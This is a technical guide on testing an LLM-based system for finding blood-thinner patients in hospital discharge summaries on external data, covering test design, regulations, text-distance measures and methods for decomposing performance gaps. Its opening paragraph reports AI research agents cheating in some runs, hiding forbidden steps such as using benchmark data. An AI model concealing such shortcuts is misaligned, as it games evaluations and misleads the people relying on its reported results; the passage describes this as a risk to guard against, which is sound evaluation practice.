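Another risk is that AI agents helping to develop a system may cheat. Chen and colleagues monitored 1,601 runs by their automated researchers and excluded the 2.4% that involved cheating. In some of these runs, the agent hid a forbidden step, such as using benchmark data. The team used the operating system's access controls to block the agents from the hidden benchmarks. An evaluator who lets an agent tune a prompt should protect the external records in the same way.

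### Freeze the system before the test

Once the sources are ready, Northfield should freeze everything that could affect the result: the model version, the prompt and its examples, any threshold, the code that turns the model's output into a yes or no, and the scoring code. Suppliers sometimes update a commercial model without changing its name, so the evaluator should request a dated version and record the date of the test.

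Freezing matters because choosing between versions by their external scores inflates the winner's score. Suppose ten prompts all have a true accuracy of 84%, and Northfield tests each on the same 200 external records. If their errors were independent, the highest-scoring prompt would score about 4 points too high on average. With a correlation of 0.5 between their scores, it would still score almost 3 points too high.

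Chen and colleagues chose which training method to examine further by picking the leading candidate with the best score on the hidden benchmark. After that, they treated the benchmark as a validation set for this choice and used a separate audit, in which another model invents new situations, as the test.

The same applies if Northfield's staff read Millbrook's summaries and add a line to the prompt about lists that show only changes. The added line is a sensible improvement, but Millbrook has now supplied development data and is no longer an external source. Northfield's staff could run the final test at another of the five hospitals that use the template. If each hospital wants its own version of the prompt, each version needs a local test on records that weren't used in tuning.

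### Decide in advance what gap is acceptable

The pharmacy service should set a pass mark before the test, because people who want the system to succeed will find reasons why a sensitivity of 0.83 is good enough once they have seen it. The pass mark should preferably be based on the performance of what the system would replace. Suppose that pharmacists who now search the summaries by hand find 85% of the patients on blood thinners. The service could decide to use the system at a hospital only if the whole 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity there is above 0.85. If sensitivity at Northfield is 0.94, the largest acceptable source drop is just under 9 points.

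The pass mark also determines how many records the test needs. To have an 80% chance of passing, a system with a true sensitivity of $s$ and a pass mark of $s_0$ needs approximately

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\, s(1-s)}{(s-s_0)^2}$$

patients who take a blood thinner. With a true sensitivity of 0.92, that comes to 118 patients. Since three in ten take the drug, the evaluator needs about 400 summaries, as in the plan for the three main hospitals. With a true sensitivity of 0.90, the number rises to 282 patients, or about 940 summaries. A test with too few records will often fail a good system.

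The service should also decide what it will do after each result. If Millbrook fails, for example, the service could keep the manual search there while Northfield improves the prompt, and then test again on new summaries. A regional average would be a poor basis for the decision, because good results at eleven hospitals don't help the patients at the twelfth.

### What regulators and journals require

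The European Union's AI Act sets binding rules on test data for systems it classes as high-risk. The amended text of the European Commission's *Article 10* requires test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the system's intended purpose. As far as that purpose requires, the data must also reflect the "geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" where people will use the system. If developers don't train a model to build the system, these requirements apply only to the test data. Under *Article 42*, the law presumes that a system meets the rule about settings if its developers trained and tested it on data that reflect the intended setting.

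These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, applies them from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and the courts, and from 2 August 2028 to products under Annex I, which include medical devices. The later date would apply to the Northfield system if it counted as a medical device that needs an outside assessment.

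Like targeted validation, Article 10 requires data that fit the intended use, but it doesn't require an external source. A developer who drew both training and test data from all twelve hospitals could meet the rule about settings without any OOD test, which is reasonable if the system is used only in those hospitals.

The US Food and Drug Administration published draft guidance on AI-enabled medical devices in January 2025. It recommends that manufacturers test a device on data that represent its intended patients and are independent of the development data. The guidance isn't binding.

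Medical journals have a different concern, which is whether readers can tell what the researchers did. Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues (2025), in *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models*, provide a checklist of 19 main items and 50 subitems. Many of them correspond to steps in choosing a source:

| Step | What researchers should report |
|---|---|
| Intended use | The target population, the users and the system's place in patient care |
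| Sources | Where the training, tuning and test data came from, and why the researchers chose them |
| Differences | Key characteristics of the development and test data, for each source or setting |
| Labels | The annotation guide with examples, the number and background of the annotators, and their agreement |
| Contamination | The dates of the oldest and newest text in the development and test data, and the model's last training date |
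| Freezing | The model's version, the data used to develop the prompts, and the date of the test if the model is closed |

The checklist calls for results on metrics chosen in advance, but it has no item for an acceptable gap. Gallifant and colleagues stress that it covers only reporting, not how to evaluate a model, so a study can complete every item and still have used an unsuitable source. *A Fine-Tuned Large Language Model Workflow to Support Risk of Bias Assessment* follows the checklist and includes an external validation. An expert panel meets every three months to consider changes to the checklist, so researchers should consult the current version on the guideline's website before they plan a test.

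## Measuring how far a source lies from the development data

Several measures express the distance between two collections of text, such as Millbrook's and Northfield's discharge summaries, as a single number. This gives an evaluator an estimate of the overall difference, which a list of individual differences doesn't provide. The measures need no labels, so an evaluator can calculate them for every hospital in the region before anyone annotates a record. Most of the evidence suggests that distance doesn't predict the drop in performance, so these measures probably can't replace much of the labeling.

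### Word frequencies

Jensen-Shannon divergence compares how often each word occurs. The evaluator works out each word's share of all the words in each collection, which gives two distributions, $P$ and $Q$, and averages them into a mixture, $M = (P + Q)/2$. The divergence is then

$$JS(P, Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_w P(w)\log_2\frac{P(w)}{M(w)} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_w Q(w)\log_2\frac{Q(w)}{M(w)}$$

The Jensen-Shannon divergence between the word distributions of two collections, computed with base-2 logarithms, is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no words in common. It compares each distribution with the average of the two instead of directly with the other, which avoids dividing by zero when a word occurs in only one collection.

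Suppose that the two hospitals used only three words, and that Northfield usually wrote a blood thinner's generic name, apixaban, while Millbrook preferred the brand name, Eliquis:

| Word | Northfield, $P$ | Millbrook, $Q$ | Mixture, $M$ | $P\log_2(P/M)$ | $Q\log_2(Q/M)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tablets | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| apixaban | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.271 | −0.132 |
| Eliquis | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.25 | −0.132 | 0.271 |
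| Sum | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.139 | 0.139 |

The divergence is 0.139, the average of the last two sums. If each hospital used only its own name for the drug, the divergence would be 0.5.

Some versions of the formula give the larger collection more weight. Lu, Henchion and Mac Namee (2020), in *Diverging Divergences*, advise against this because it can mislead. For example, if Northfield supplied nine times as much text as Millbrook, the weighted divergence in the extreme case would fall from 0.5 to 0.23, even though neither hospital's word use had changed.

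The measure counts apixaban and its brand name, Eliquis, as unrelated words, so it exaggerates a difference that a language model can easily handle. It also ignores word order, so "Stop warfarin, start apixaban" and "stop apixaban, start warfarin" have a divergence of 0. Evaluators often remove very common words before counting, and many standard lists of these words include "no" and "not", which matter a great deal in a clinical note.

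### Embeddings and MAUVE

An embedding model converts each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The evaluator can average the vectors of each collection and take the cosine of the angle between the two averages, $a$ and $b$:

$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert\,\lVert b \rVert}$$

A value of 1 means the averages point in the same direction. The two names for the drug now count as similar. But averaging hides how much the summaries vary, so a hospital with both very short and very long summaries could have the same average as one where every summary is of medium length.

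MAUVE compares whole distributions of vectors. Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) designed it to measure how closely machine-written text resembles human text, but it works for any two collections. It embeds every text, clusters the vectors from both collections together, and calculates the share of each collection that falls into each cluster. These shares form two distributions, $P$ and $Q$, over clusters instead of words.

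Next, the program forms many mixtures, $R_\lambda = \lambda P + (1-\lambda)Q$, with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. For each mixture it calculates two divergences of the kind summed in the table above. One is large if $Q$ contains kinds of text that are rare in $P$, and the other is large if $P$ contains kinds that are rare in $Q$. The program rescales both values so that 1 means no divergence, and each pair gives a point on a curve. MAUVE is the area under that curve. It is 1 for identical distributions and close to 0 for collections that barely overlap, so a low score means a large distance.

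MAUVE treats the two kinds of mismatch alike, although they matter differently to an evaluator. If a small hospital writes only one of the many kinds of summary that Northfield writes, MAUVE will be low, but the system will meet nothing new there. (Jensen-Shannon divergence has the same weakness.)

The documentation for the *MAUVE* software recommends comparing scores with each other rather than interpreting a single score, because a score's size depends on the settings. It also calls for at least a few thousand texts from each collection, since smaller samples make the collections look more alike than they are.

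### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. The evaluator fine-tunes a model on the development data and has it assign a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) in the external records, given the tokens before it. For $n$ tokens, the perplexity is

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})\right)$$

If the model gave every token a probability of one in four, the perplexity would be 4. Perplexity rises when the external records contain something new, but not merely because they lack something that Northfield's have, whereas MAUVE is sensitive to both differences.

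Pretraining makes perplexity a weaker measure of distance, because a model trained on a large part of the internet has low perplexity on most text. Perplexity also depends on features unrelated to the task. Typing errors raise it, and standard paragraphs a hospital pastes into every letter lower it.

### Why the measures need a baseline

Two text samples from the same hospital almost never have identical word frequencies, so a distance above zero doesn't show that the sources differ. *Corpus similarity and homogeneity via word frequency* describes dividing one collection at random into halves, measuring the distance between them, and repeating this with other random halves. The results show how much distance arises by chance and how varied the collection is. Random halves of the text from a teaching hospital with thirty specialties will differ more than halves from a clinic that only replaces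 hips, so the same distance to a third hospital is weaker evidence of a difference for the teaching hospital.

The baseline has to use samples the same size as those in the real comparison, because sample size biases the measures. Small samples inflate both Jensen-Shannon divergence, which makes collections look further apart, and MAUVE, which makes them look more similar. When the baseline compares two halves of a set of clinical notes, all of a patient's records should go into the same half, or the halves will share paragraphs and look too similar.

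### LENS: distance and performance in 192 settings

The largest recent test of whether distance predicts losses is *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, from April 2026, which introduces a method called LENS. The data came from WildChat, a collection of a million conversations with OpenAI's models between April 2023 and May 2024. Users had free access in return for letting researchers keep their prompts. The researchers took the first prompt and answer from 479,000 English conversations and divided them in three ways:

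| Division | Groups | Example of a setting | Settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 12 periods of equal size, called months | Train on months 0–2, test on month 5 | 64 |
| User group | 8 groups, by when users first appeared and how many prompts they sent per day | Train on early, infrequent users, test on late, frequent ones | 56 |
| Place | 9 cities and regions | Train on Tokyo, test on California | 72 |

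These divisions gave 27 training sets, each with 5,000 or 10,000 prompts. The researchers fine-tuned Llama3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B on each set, producing 81 models. In every setting, they compared the imported model with a local one fine-tuned from the same base model on prompts from the target group. Both models answered 100 new prompts from that group, and GPT-4o picked the better answer or declared a tie. The comparison is therefore closer to a target drop than to a source drop.

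The distances in this table are averages over the three base models. For all three measures, a lower value means a larger distance. The Δ-score uses embeddings to estimate how well one collection represents another, and a score of 0.5 means no shift. BLEU measures the overlap in short runs of words.

| Division | MAUVE | Δ-score | BLEU | Imported model lost | Won | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
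| Random samples | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.57 | – | – | – |
| User group | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Time | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| Place | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 88% | 1% | 9% |

A BLEU of 0.49 between user groups is only 0.08 below the 0.57 between two random samples of the same prompts. Without this baseline, a reader could take the 0.49 to mean that half of the wording had changed.

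Larger distances did not consistently go with more frequent losses. On every measure, user groups were closer to each other than time periods were, but imported models lost about twice as often across user groups. Places were much farther apart than user groups, but the loss rate was almost the same. Perplexity was the least useful measure because user groups were slightly closer together on it than random samples were.

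Within a single division of the data, such as by place or by time period, losses often rose with distance. As the gap between the training months and the test month grew, MAUVE fell and the imported model lost more often. Models trained on Tokyo's prompts and tested on California's had a MAUVE of 0.54, unusually high for two places, and lost 77% of comparisons instead of the usual 88%. Across divisions, however, the same distance could go with very different loss rates. The average MAUVE for time periods was also 0.54, but models there lost only 44% of comparisons.

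Part of this contrast comes from the design. For a test on month 5, the local model's training prompts came from months 0 to 5, which include the months that supplied the imported model's prompts. The two models therefore learned from partly similar data, which reduced the local model's advantage. For user groups and places, the two models' training prompts came from separate groups. LENS also gives no baseline for how often a model would lose to another trained on a different random sample of the same prompts.

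The paper's abstract describes "large performance drops (73% average loss)". The 73% is the share of comparisons that the imported models lost, averaged over all settings, not a fall in accuracy. A model could lose that many comparisons by giving only slightly worse answers. Two equally good models that never tied would each lose 50%. For time periods, the imported models had a modest disadvantage, losing 44% of comparisons and winning 37%.

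A single judge, GPT-4o, gave all the verdicts. It was instructed to ignore the order and length of the answers, but it may not have. The base models had only 7 to 14 billion parameters, and larger models may depend less on whose prompts they were tuned on. With 100 prompts per base model, the loss rate in a single setting is uncertain by up to 10 points either way. The distances came from samples of 1,000 prompts, fewer than MAUVE's developers recommend.

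The researchers learned more about what had changed by reading 90 pairs of contrasting prompts. Later prompts were longer and contained more formatting instructions, and heavy users often reused templates. One of the prompts from Paris was in French, although the study was meant to include only English.

### Why distance and drop come apart

Earlier results on small models were more encouraging. In *Domain Divergences*, Kashyap, Hazarika and colleagues (2020) compared 12 measures across 130 changes of domain, using a fine-tuned DistilBERT. The correlation between Jensen-Shannon divergence and the drop in performance was 0.41 for labeling parts of speech, 0.48 for finding names and 0.71 for sentiment analysis. A correlation of 0.71 means that distance accounts for about half of the variation in the drops, and 0.41 for about a sixth. Cosine similarity, the popular choice, had correlations of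 0.02, 0.22 and −0.01 on the same three tasks. No measure was best on all three.

Calderon and colleagues chose Jensen-Shannon divergence because of these results and calculated its correlation with the source drop and the target drop across their seven tasks. Their models also date from before 2025.

| Task | Fine-tuned: source drop | Fine-tuned: target drop | Prompted: source drop | Prompted: target drop |
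|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment analysis | 0.43 | 0.73 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| Aspect-based sentiment | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| Question answering | −0.02 | 0.02 | −0.04 | −0.08 |
| Question generation | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Summarization | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Title generation | 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.00 |

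Distance predicted almost nothing for prompted models, partly because their performance drops were small. For fine-tuned models, it predicted the target drop better than the source drop in every task. This makes sense because the source drop also depends on how hard each domain is, which a distance between texts does not measure.

An experiment by Yauney, Reif and Mimno (2023), in *Data Similarity is Not Enough to Explain Language Model Performance*, shows that a text's distance from the pretraining data does not by itself determine how hard a task is. A model had to decide whether a post came from a forum on bicycles or one on theoretical computer science. Translating the posts from English into other languages made them less similar to the model's mostly English pretraining data, and accuracy fell. The researchers then had the model decide whether posts from the same forums were written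 before or after noon. The distances were nearly the same, but accuracy was no better than guessing in any language.

Yauney and colleagues also compared pretraining data with the varied tasks in the BIG-bench Lite benchmark. None of their six measures correlated significantly with performance after correction for the number of tests, and the measures did not correlate significantly with each other. For a model fine-tuned on the GLUE benchmark, test examples that resembled the fine-tuning data were no easier than the rest. They say that this doesn't disprove a link between similarity and performance. Their models had at most about 7 billion parameters, and the best of them showed correlations of about −0.65 between word-pair divergence and performance, although these were not significant after the strict correction.

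The measured distance can also be zero when the right answer changes, as with a non-compete clause that has the same wording in California and Florida. Millbrook's template leaves out unchanged medicines, which changes what a list means but hardly affects the word frequencies of a whole summary. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2026) divides a shift into observable and unobservable parts, and argues that the usual corrections deal only with the observable part. It proposes calculating how bad performance could get for a given strength of the unobservable part, which is more honest than assuming it is absent.

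Performance can even fall less on more distant sources. *Detecting the Machine* (2026) took detectors trained to tell one language model's text from human text and tested them on text from other models. On all three of the study's distance measures, the detectors tended to lose less performance on the more distant models. One possible reason is that text unlike the training model's output can also be unlike human text, which makes it easier to detect.

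### Measuring distance patient by patient

Azizmalayeri and colleagues recommend separating familiar patients from unfamiliar ones. A single distance between two hospitals can't do this, so their May 2026 proposal measures distance for each patient.

An autoencoder can measure how far a patient's data lies from the development data. It is a neural network that compresses the data into a few numbers and then tries to reconstruct the original. After training on the development data, it accurately reconstructs data from patients similar to those in the development data and does badly on unusual ones, so the reconstruction error serves as a distance. A developer can train the autoencoder once and share it with other hospitals, which then don't need access to the original patients' records.

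If the model will stay at the development hospitals, the evaluator should weight the external patients to match the mix of patients at those hospitals. Suppose 20% of the development patients have had heart surgery before, compared with 10% at the external hospital. Each external patient with previous surgery then counts double, and each of the others counts slightly less than once. If the reweighted score matches the in-domain score, the difference in patients explains the drop. If the model will move to the external hospital, the external patients already represent the target population, so the evaluator does not reweight them and scores familiar and unfamiliar patients separately.

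The researchers tried this on 10,693 patients from five Dutch hospitals who had received a new heart valve through a catheter. They developed a conventional model to predict death within 30 days, leaving out each hospital in turn for the external test. They measured performance with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for death, 0 for survival), so lower is better.

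The model scored worse at four of the five hospitals than on the in-domain test. After reweighting, the gap shrank or disappeared at three of them but remained larger at Hospital 5. That hospital had inserted the valve through an artery in the leg in only 56% of patients, compared with 80–95% elsewhere. Reweighting can balance only recorded differences such as this one. At all five hospitals, the model did markedly worse on unfamiliar patients than on familiar ones.

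This last result is less serious than it looks, because the best possible Brier score depends on the patient's risk. If a patient's true risk of death is $p$, even a perfect prediction has an expected score of $p(1-p)$, which is 0.029 at a risk of 3% and 0.09 at a risk of 10%. If unfamiliar patients are also sicker, their scores will be worse under any model, including one developed at their own hospital. The comparison therefore needs a local model, for the same reason that a source drop does.

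Azizmalayeri and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar is also somewhat arbitrary, so they plot performance by tenths of the distance score as well. Their data were tables of measurements such as age and kidney function. Someone could make the same plot for discharge summaries, using embeddings or perplexity to measure distance, but the GLUE result suggests that similar texts aren't necessarily easier.

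### What a distance is good for

Distance is still useful for describing a source and for noticing that a test is too easy or too extreme. Suppose that the evaluator in the Northfield example compares samples of 200 summaries and gets these Jensen-Shannon divergences:

| Compared with Northfield's 2025 summaries | Divergence |
|---|---|
| Another random sample of the same summaries | 0.02 |
| Southgate | 0.03 |
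| Millbrook | 0.09 |
| Saltmarsh | 0.11 |
| The other eight hospitals | 0.03 to 0.12 |
| The public research database from abroad | 0.34 |

Southgate's wording differs from Northfield's barely more than it would by chance, so a good score there would be weak evidence about hospitals that write differently. The three main test hospitals cover nearly the whole range of distances that the system will meet in the region. The foreign database lies far outside that range, which is another reason to leave it out. If all three test hospitals had been at a distance of 0.03, the evaluator would have wanted to replace one with a more distant hospital.

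Because the divergence is a sum over words, the evaluator can also list the words that contribute most to it. If "Eliquis" is near the top, they can check whether the system recognizes brand names. After deployment, the pharmacy service could repeat the calculation monthly. A sudden rise might mean that a hospital has introduced a new template and that someone should label a fresh sample.

These uses all work even if the distance doesn't predict how much performance will drop. Labeling some of Millbrook's summaries is a better way to estimate how well the system will do there. Calderon and colleagues likewise conclude that performance on a target is hard to predict without knowledge of it, such as a sample of labeled data.

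## Finding out what a gap is made of

Suppose labeling some of Millbrook's summaries reveals ten more errors per hundred than at Northfield. The remedy depends on what causes this gap. If Millbrook just writes more of the long, complicated summaries that also cause errors at Northfield, the developers can add more of these to the development data. If a medicine list without a blood thinner means something different at Millbrook, more Northfield summaries won't help, and someone has to label Millbrook's or tell the system which template it is reading. If the system misreads summaries that any pharmacist would find clear, the developers need a better prompt or a better model.

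### Splitting a gap by hand

The simplest case has only two kinds of record, short notes and long ones.

| | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Share of short notes | 80% | 20% |
| Share of long notes | 20% | 80% |
| Error rate on short notes | 5% | 5% |
| Error rate on long notes | 15% | 20% |
| Total error rate | 7% | 17% |

To separate the causes, the evaluator combines the source's error rates with the target's mix of notes:

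$$0.2 \times 5\% + 0.8 \times 15\% = 13\%$$

The change in mix therefore accounts for 6 of the 10 points, and worse performance on long notes for the other 4.

This split depends on the order of the steps. If the evaluator first applies the target's error rates to the source's mix, the total is 8%, so worse performance accounts for only 1 point and the mix for 9. Both calculations are correct, but they differ because the extra errors on long notes add more to the total where long notes are common. Evaluators should therefore state which order they used.

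A bigger problem is that calculating the 13% requires the source's error rate on every kind of note in the target. If the source had no long notes, there would be no 15% to put into the formula.

### DISDE: comparing sources where they overlap

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, propose a more general method called DISDE (distribution shift decomposition). Write $P$ for the source and $Q$ for the target, and let $R_P(x)$ and $R_Q(x)$ be the system's expected error on input $x$ at each. An evaluator can compare $R_P$ and $R_Q$ only for inputs that occur at both places, because the source has no evidence about notes that nobody there writes. DISDE therefore makes the comparison on a shared mix of inputs, $S$:

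$$s(x) \propto \frac{p(x)\,q(x)}{p(x) + q(x)}$$

An input has a high weight in this mix if it is common at both places and a low weight if it is rare at either. The gap then has three terms:

$$\underbrace{E_S[R_P] - E_P[R_P]}_{\text{more hard cases}} + \underbrace{E_S[R_Q - R_P]}_{\text{changed relation}} + \underbrace{E_Q[R_Q] - E_S[R_Q]}_{\text{newer cases}}$$

In the example, the shared mix is half short notes and half long ones. The source's error rate on that mix is 10%, and the target's is 12.5%.

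| Term | Calculation | Points | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| More hard cases | 10 − 7 | 3 | Give such cases more weight in the development data |
| Changed relation between input and answer | 12.5 − 10 | 2.5 | Label data from the target, or add missing information to the input |
| Newer cases, rare or absent at the source | 17 − 12.5 | 4.5 | Collect and label cases of this kind |

The mix now accounts for 7.5 points, between the 6 and 9 points from the simpler calculations. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that the division between hard and newer cases can be somewhat arbitrary, and long notes contribute to both here.

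Real records differ in more than length, so the evaluator can't calculate the shared mix by counting. They instead train a classifier to estimate, from the input alone, which place a record came from. With equal numbers of records from both places, each source record is weighted by its estimated probability of being a target record, and each target record by its estimated probability of being a source record. In the example, a long note has a 0.8 chance of coming from the target, so long source notes get a weight of 0.8 and short ones 0.2. Long and short notes then each make up half of the source's total weight. Training the classifier requires no task labels, but measuring the model's errors requires them from both places.

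Cai and colleagues tried DISDE on US census data. A model that predicted whether people had a job was 70% accurate in West Virginia, where its training data came from, and 61% accurate in Maryland. DISDE attributed a substantial part of the drop to a change in the relation between the model's inputs and employment. The researchers had withheld each person's education, which affects employment and tends to be higher in Maryland. Once they added it, accuracy in Maryland rose to 70% without any training data from there.

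The researchers also trained a model only on people aged 25 or younger and tested it on the general population. DISDE attributed the drop in accuracy to kinds of cases missing from the training data, and training on all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73%. When the training data included all ages but had too many young people, DISDE attributed more of the drop to hard cases, and reweighting the existing data raised accuracy from 69% to 80%. The method pointed to a useful remedy both times, but the researchers had created these shifts themselves and knew the causes in advance.

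### Finding the variables and the people affected

A large term for changed relations doesn't show which relation changed. Feng, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies*, first divide a gap much as DISDE does, then rank the variables within each part. For each variable, they estimate how well a shift in that variable alone would explain how performance changes from one group of people to another. A variable's score is its Shapley value, which is its average contribution over all combinations with the other variables.

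In an example using census data, a model predicted whether people had public health insurance. Its accuracy fell from 84% in Nebraska to 66% in Louisiana, mainly because the relation between people's characteristics and their insurance was different in Louisiana. Annual income was by far the most important variable, perhaps because the cost of living differs between the states.

A second model predicted whether patients would return to the hospital within 30 days. Its accuracy was 70% for patients in general and 53% for those with heart failure, and here the gap came mainly from a different mix of patients. Nearly every variable had a significantly different average in the two groups, so just comparing averages would have been little help. The decomposition singled out two diagnoses, one related to drugs or toxins and the other to mental or substance use disorders in remission. The hospital's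 clinicians found this plausible because more than 80% of its heart failure patients had reported substance use.

These averages can still hide a group for whom the model has become much worse. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method called SHIFT to look for such groups. The user sets minimum thresholds for the size of the group and its loss of accuracy. SHIFT searches one part of the data for a group that seems to meet both thresholds, then uses the rest to test whether the loss is real. If it is, SHIFT tests whether a change in just a few variables could explain it.

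They applied it to a model that predicted readmission for heart failure patients and was moved from an academic hospital to one that treats patients regardless of their ability to pay. Accuracy fell by 6.1 points on average, but by 15.4 points in a group containing 41.8% of the new hospital's patients. The leading explanation was the number of emergency visits, which the researchers found was recorded differently in the two hospitals' data extracts. Correcting this discrepancy fixed part of the problem without retraining the model, and the test for a changed mix of patients no longer found a significant loss in any group.

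SHIFT can also guide retraining. For another insurance model moved from Nebraska to Louisiana, the researchers updated only the predictions for the affected group, using only the demographic variables that SHIFT had flagged. The AUROC in Louisiana rose from 0.692 to 0.748, compared with 0.730 when they retrained the model on all variables for everyone. The intervals overlap, so this is weak evidence that the targeted update is better overall. But the general update seems to have worsened predictions for one group, whose AUROC was 0.418 after the general update and 0.664 after the targeted one.

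The two studies explain the gap between the same two states differently, one by income and the other by demographics. Part of the reason is that Feng and colleagues treated age, sex and race as a baseline and ranked only the other variables, so their method could not have identified age. In addition, SHIFT flags a variable when its test cannot rule it out as an explanation, which is much weaker than showing that it is the cause. In a small sample, the test can rule out very little. Singh and colleagues recommend looking only for groups of at least 100 records, which would be a quarter of the 400 summaries from Millbrook.

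### What replaces variables when the input is text

Researchers built these methods for tables with columns such as age and income. A discharge summary has no columns, so the evaluator has to create some.

| Substitute | Example for discharge summaries | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata | Template, author's profession, length | Easy to get and to understand | Says little about the content |
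| Extracted concepts | Whether the list is complete, whether it uses brand names | Often suggests a remedy | Someone has to think of each concept, and the extraction may be wrong |
| Embeddings | Several hundred numbers per summary | Capture much of the content | No single number has a clear meaning |

The kind of shift DISDE shows depends on what the evaluator counts as the input. If the evaluator records only whether each list contains a blood thinner, DISDE will show a changed relation between Northfield and Millbrook. If the evaluator also records the template, the relation is stable and Millbrook just has more summaries of a different kind. Education had the same effect in the Maryland example. A changed relation may therefore only mean that the evaluator left something relevant out of the input.

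Embeddings can cause the opposite problem by making similar sources look different. If every Northfield summary has the hospital's name at the top, a classifier can identify the source almost perfectly. The shared mix would then depend on a handful of odd records, even if the medical content of the summaries overlapped almost completely. The evaluator should remove such giveaways first and check how many records carry most of the weight.

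Choosing features that make the two sources look alike doesn't help either. Cai and colleagues examined a method that trains an image model so that its internal features don't reveal which source a picture came from. On satellite images, this reduced the terms for the mix of cases but increased the term for changed relations, and the model was no more accurate on the new images than an ordinary one.

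Singh and colleagues applied SHIFT to text in one small example. DistilBERT, a small language model from before 2025, classified online comments as toxic or not. Its accuracy was 1.3 points lower on comments that mentioned women than on the rest. SHIFT used embeddings of the comments to find a group on which accuracy fell by more than 5 points because the mix of comments was different, but it couldn't identify the difference. The researchers compared the comments using GPT-4o and their own reading, and found more discussion of politics, society, race and identity in the affected group. This is a plausible explanation, but they didn't test it.

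### Allowing for hidden differences

Before the target has labels, an evaluator can calculate an adjusted estimate, such as the 13% above, from the source's error rates and the target's mix. The true error rate in the example was 17%, because something other than length also differed. Lin and colleagues distinguish two kinds of hidden difference. Some lie outside the text, such as who wrote or labeled it. Others are visible to a human reader of the text but missing from the numerical representation used for the adjustment.

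Their worst-case bound has this form:

$$\text{worst-case error} = \text{adjusted error} + \rho\,C_Y\,C_D\,\sigma\,\nu$$

The evaluator can estimate two of these quantities without target labels:

- $\sigma$ is the typical size of the variation in the system's errors that the visible features fail to predict.
- $\nu$ measures how differently the visible features are distributed at the two sources, and equals 1 if there is no difference.

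The other three describe the hidden variables, so the evaluator has to assume values for them. $C_Y$ is how much of the remaining variation in errors the hidden variables explain, $C_D$ is how much they add to the difference between the sources, and $\rho$ is how closely these two effects are correlated. The bound also assumes that records with the same visible and hidden variables have the same expected error at both sources.

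For the short and long notes, $\sigma$ is about 0.25 and $\nu$ about 1.80, so their product is 0.45. The bound then depends on the value assumed for $\rho C_Y C_D$. If it is 0.1, the worst case is 13% plus 4.5 points, or 17.5%, just above the true 17%. If it is 0.5, the worst case is nearly 36%.

Lin and colleagues tested the method on GPT-4.1, using competition problems from the MATH benchmark as the source and altered versions of them from MATH-Perturb as the target. The simple versions change only surface details such as the numbers, while the hard versions require different logic to solve. The adjusted estimate was too optimistic for both, especially for the hard problems, where the hidden variables also had to be much stronger to account for the true result. The researchers expected that MATH was in GPT-4.1's training data, so memorization may be one of these hidden variables, and comparing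 the problems' wording would not reveal it.

They also trained simple linear models, based on counts of word types or similar features, to do well in the worst case. One task was to rate how positive a sentence sounds, with sentences their writers meant to be positive as the source and sentences meant to be negative as the target. Performance on the target was best when the researchers assumed a $\rho C_Y C_D$ of about 0.8. For detecting hate speech, with comments from Reddit as the source and comments from the site Gab as the target, the best value was about 0.06. In both cases, assuming much stronger hidden variables made the models worse.

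Those two values are so far apart that an evaluator can't reuse one from another study. In the example of short and long notes, 0.06 would give a worst case of about 16%, and 0.8 would give 49%. Lin and colleagues suggest hiding a variable the evaluator has recorded and measuring how much difference it makes. At Northfield, the evaluator could leave out whether the author was a doctor or a nurse. The result would be only a rough guide to the effect of an unrecorded variable, which may matter more than the one left out.

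### Estimating accuracy from agreement between models

If several models read the same unlabeled records, the evaluator can at least measure how often they agree. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) uses this to estimate accuracy at a new source. The method relies on the linear trend that often connects in-domain and OOD accuracy. Under the right conditions, agreement between pairs of models follows nearly the same line:

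$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{OOD agreement}) = a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{in-domain agreement}) + b$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, which stretches the scale much as the logit does. The evaluator fits $a$ and $b$ from the agreement rates, then puts a model's in-domain accuracy into the same equation to predict its accuracy at the new source. If $a$ is 1 and $b$ is −0.5, a model with 90% accuracy in-domain should have about 78% at the new source. The method requires at least three models and in-domain labels, but it doesn't need external labels.

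The researchers fine-tuned models from the GPT, OPT and Llama families and predicted their scores on six language test sets. One version of the method had average errors of 0.4% to 6.6% of the true score. A method based on the models' own confidence had errors of 4% to 24%, although it did slightly better on one set. All these models date from before 2025, and the method has several weaknesses that limit its use on newer systems.

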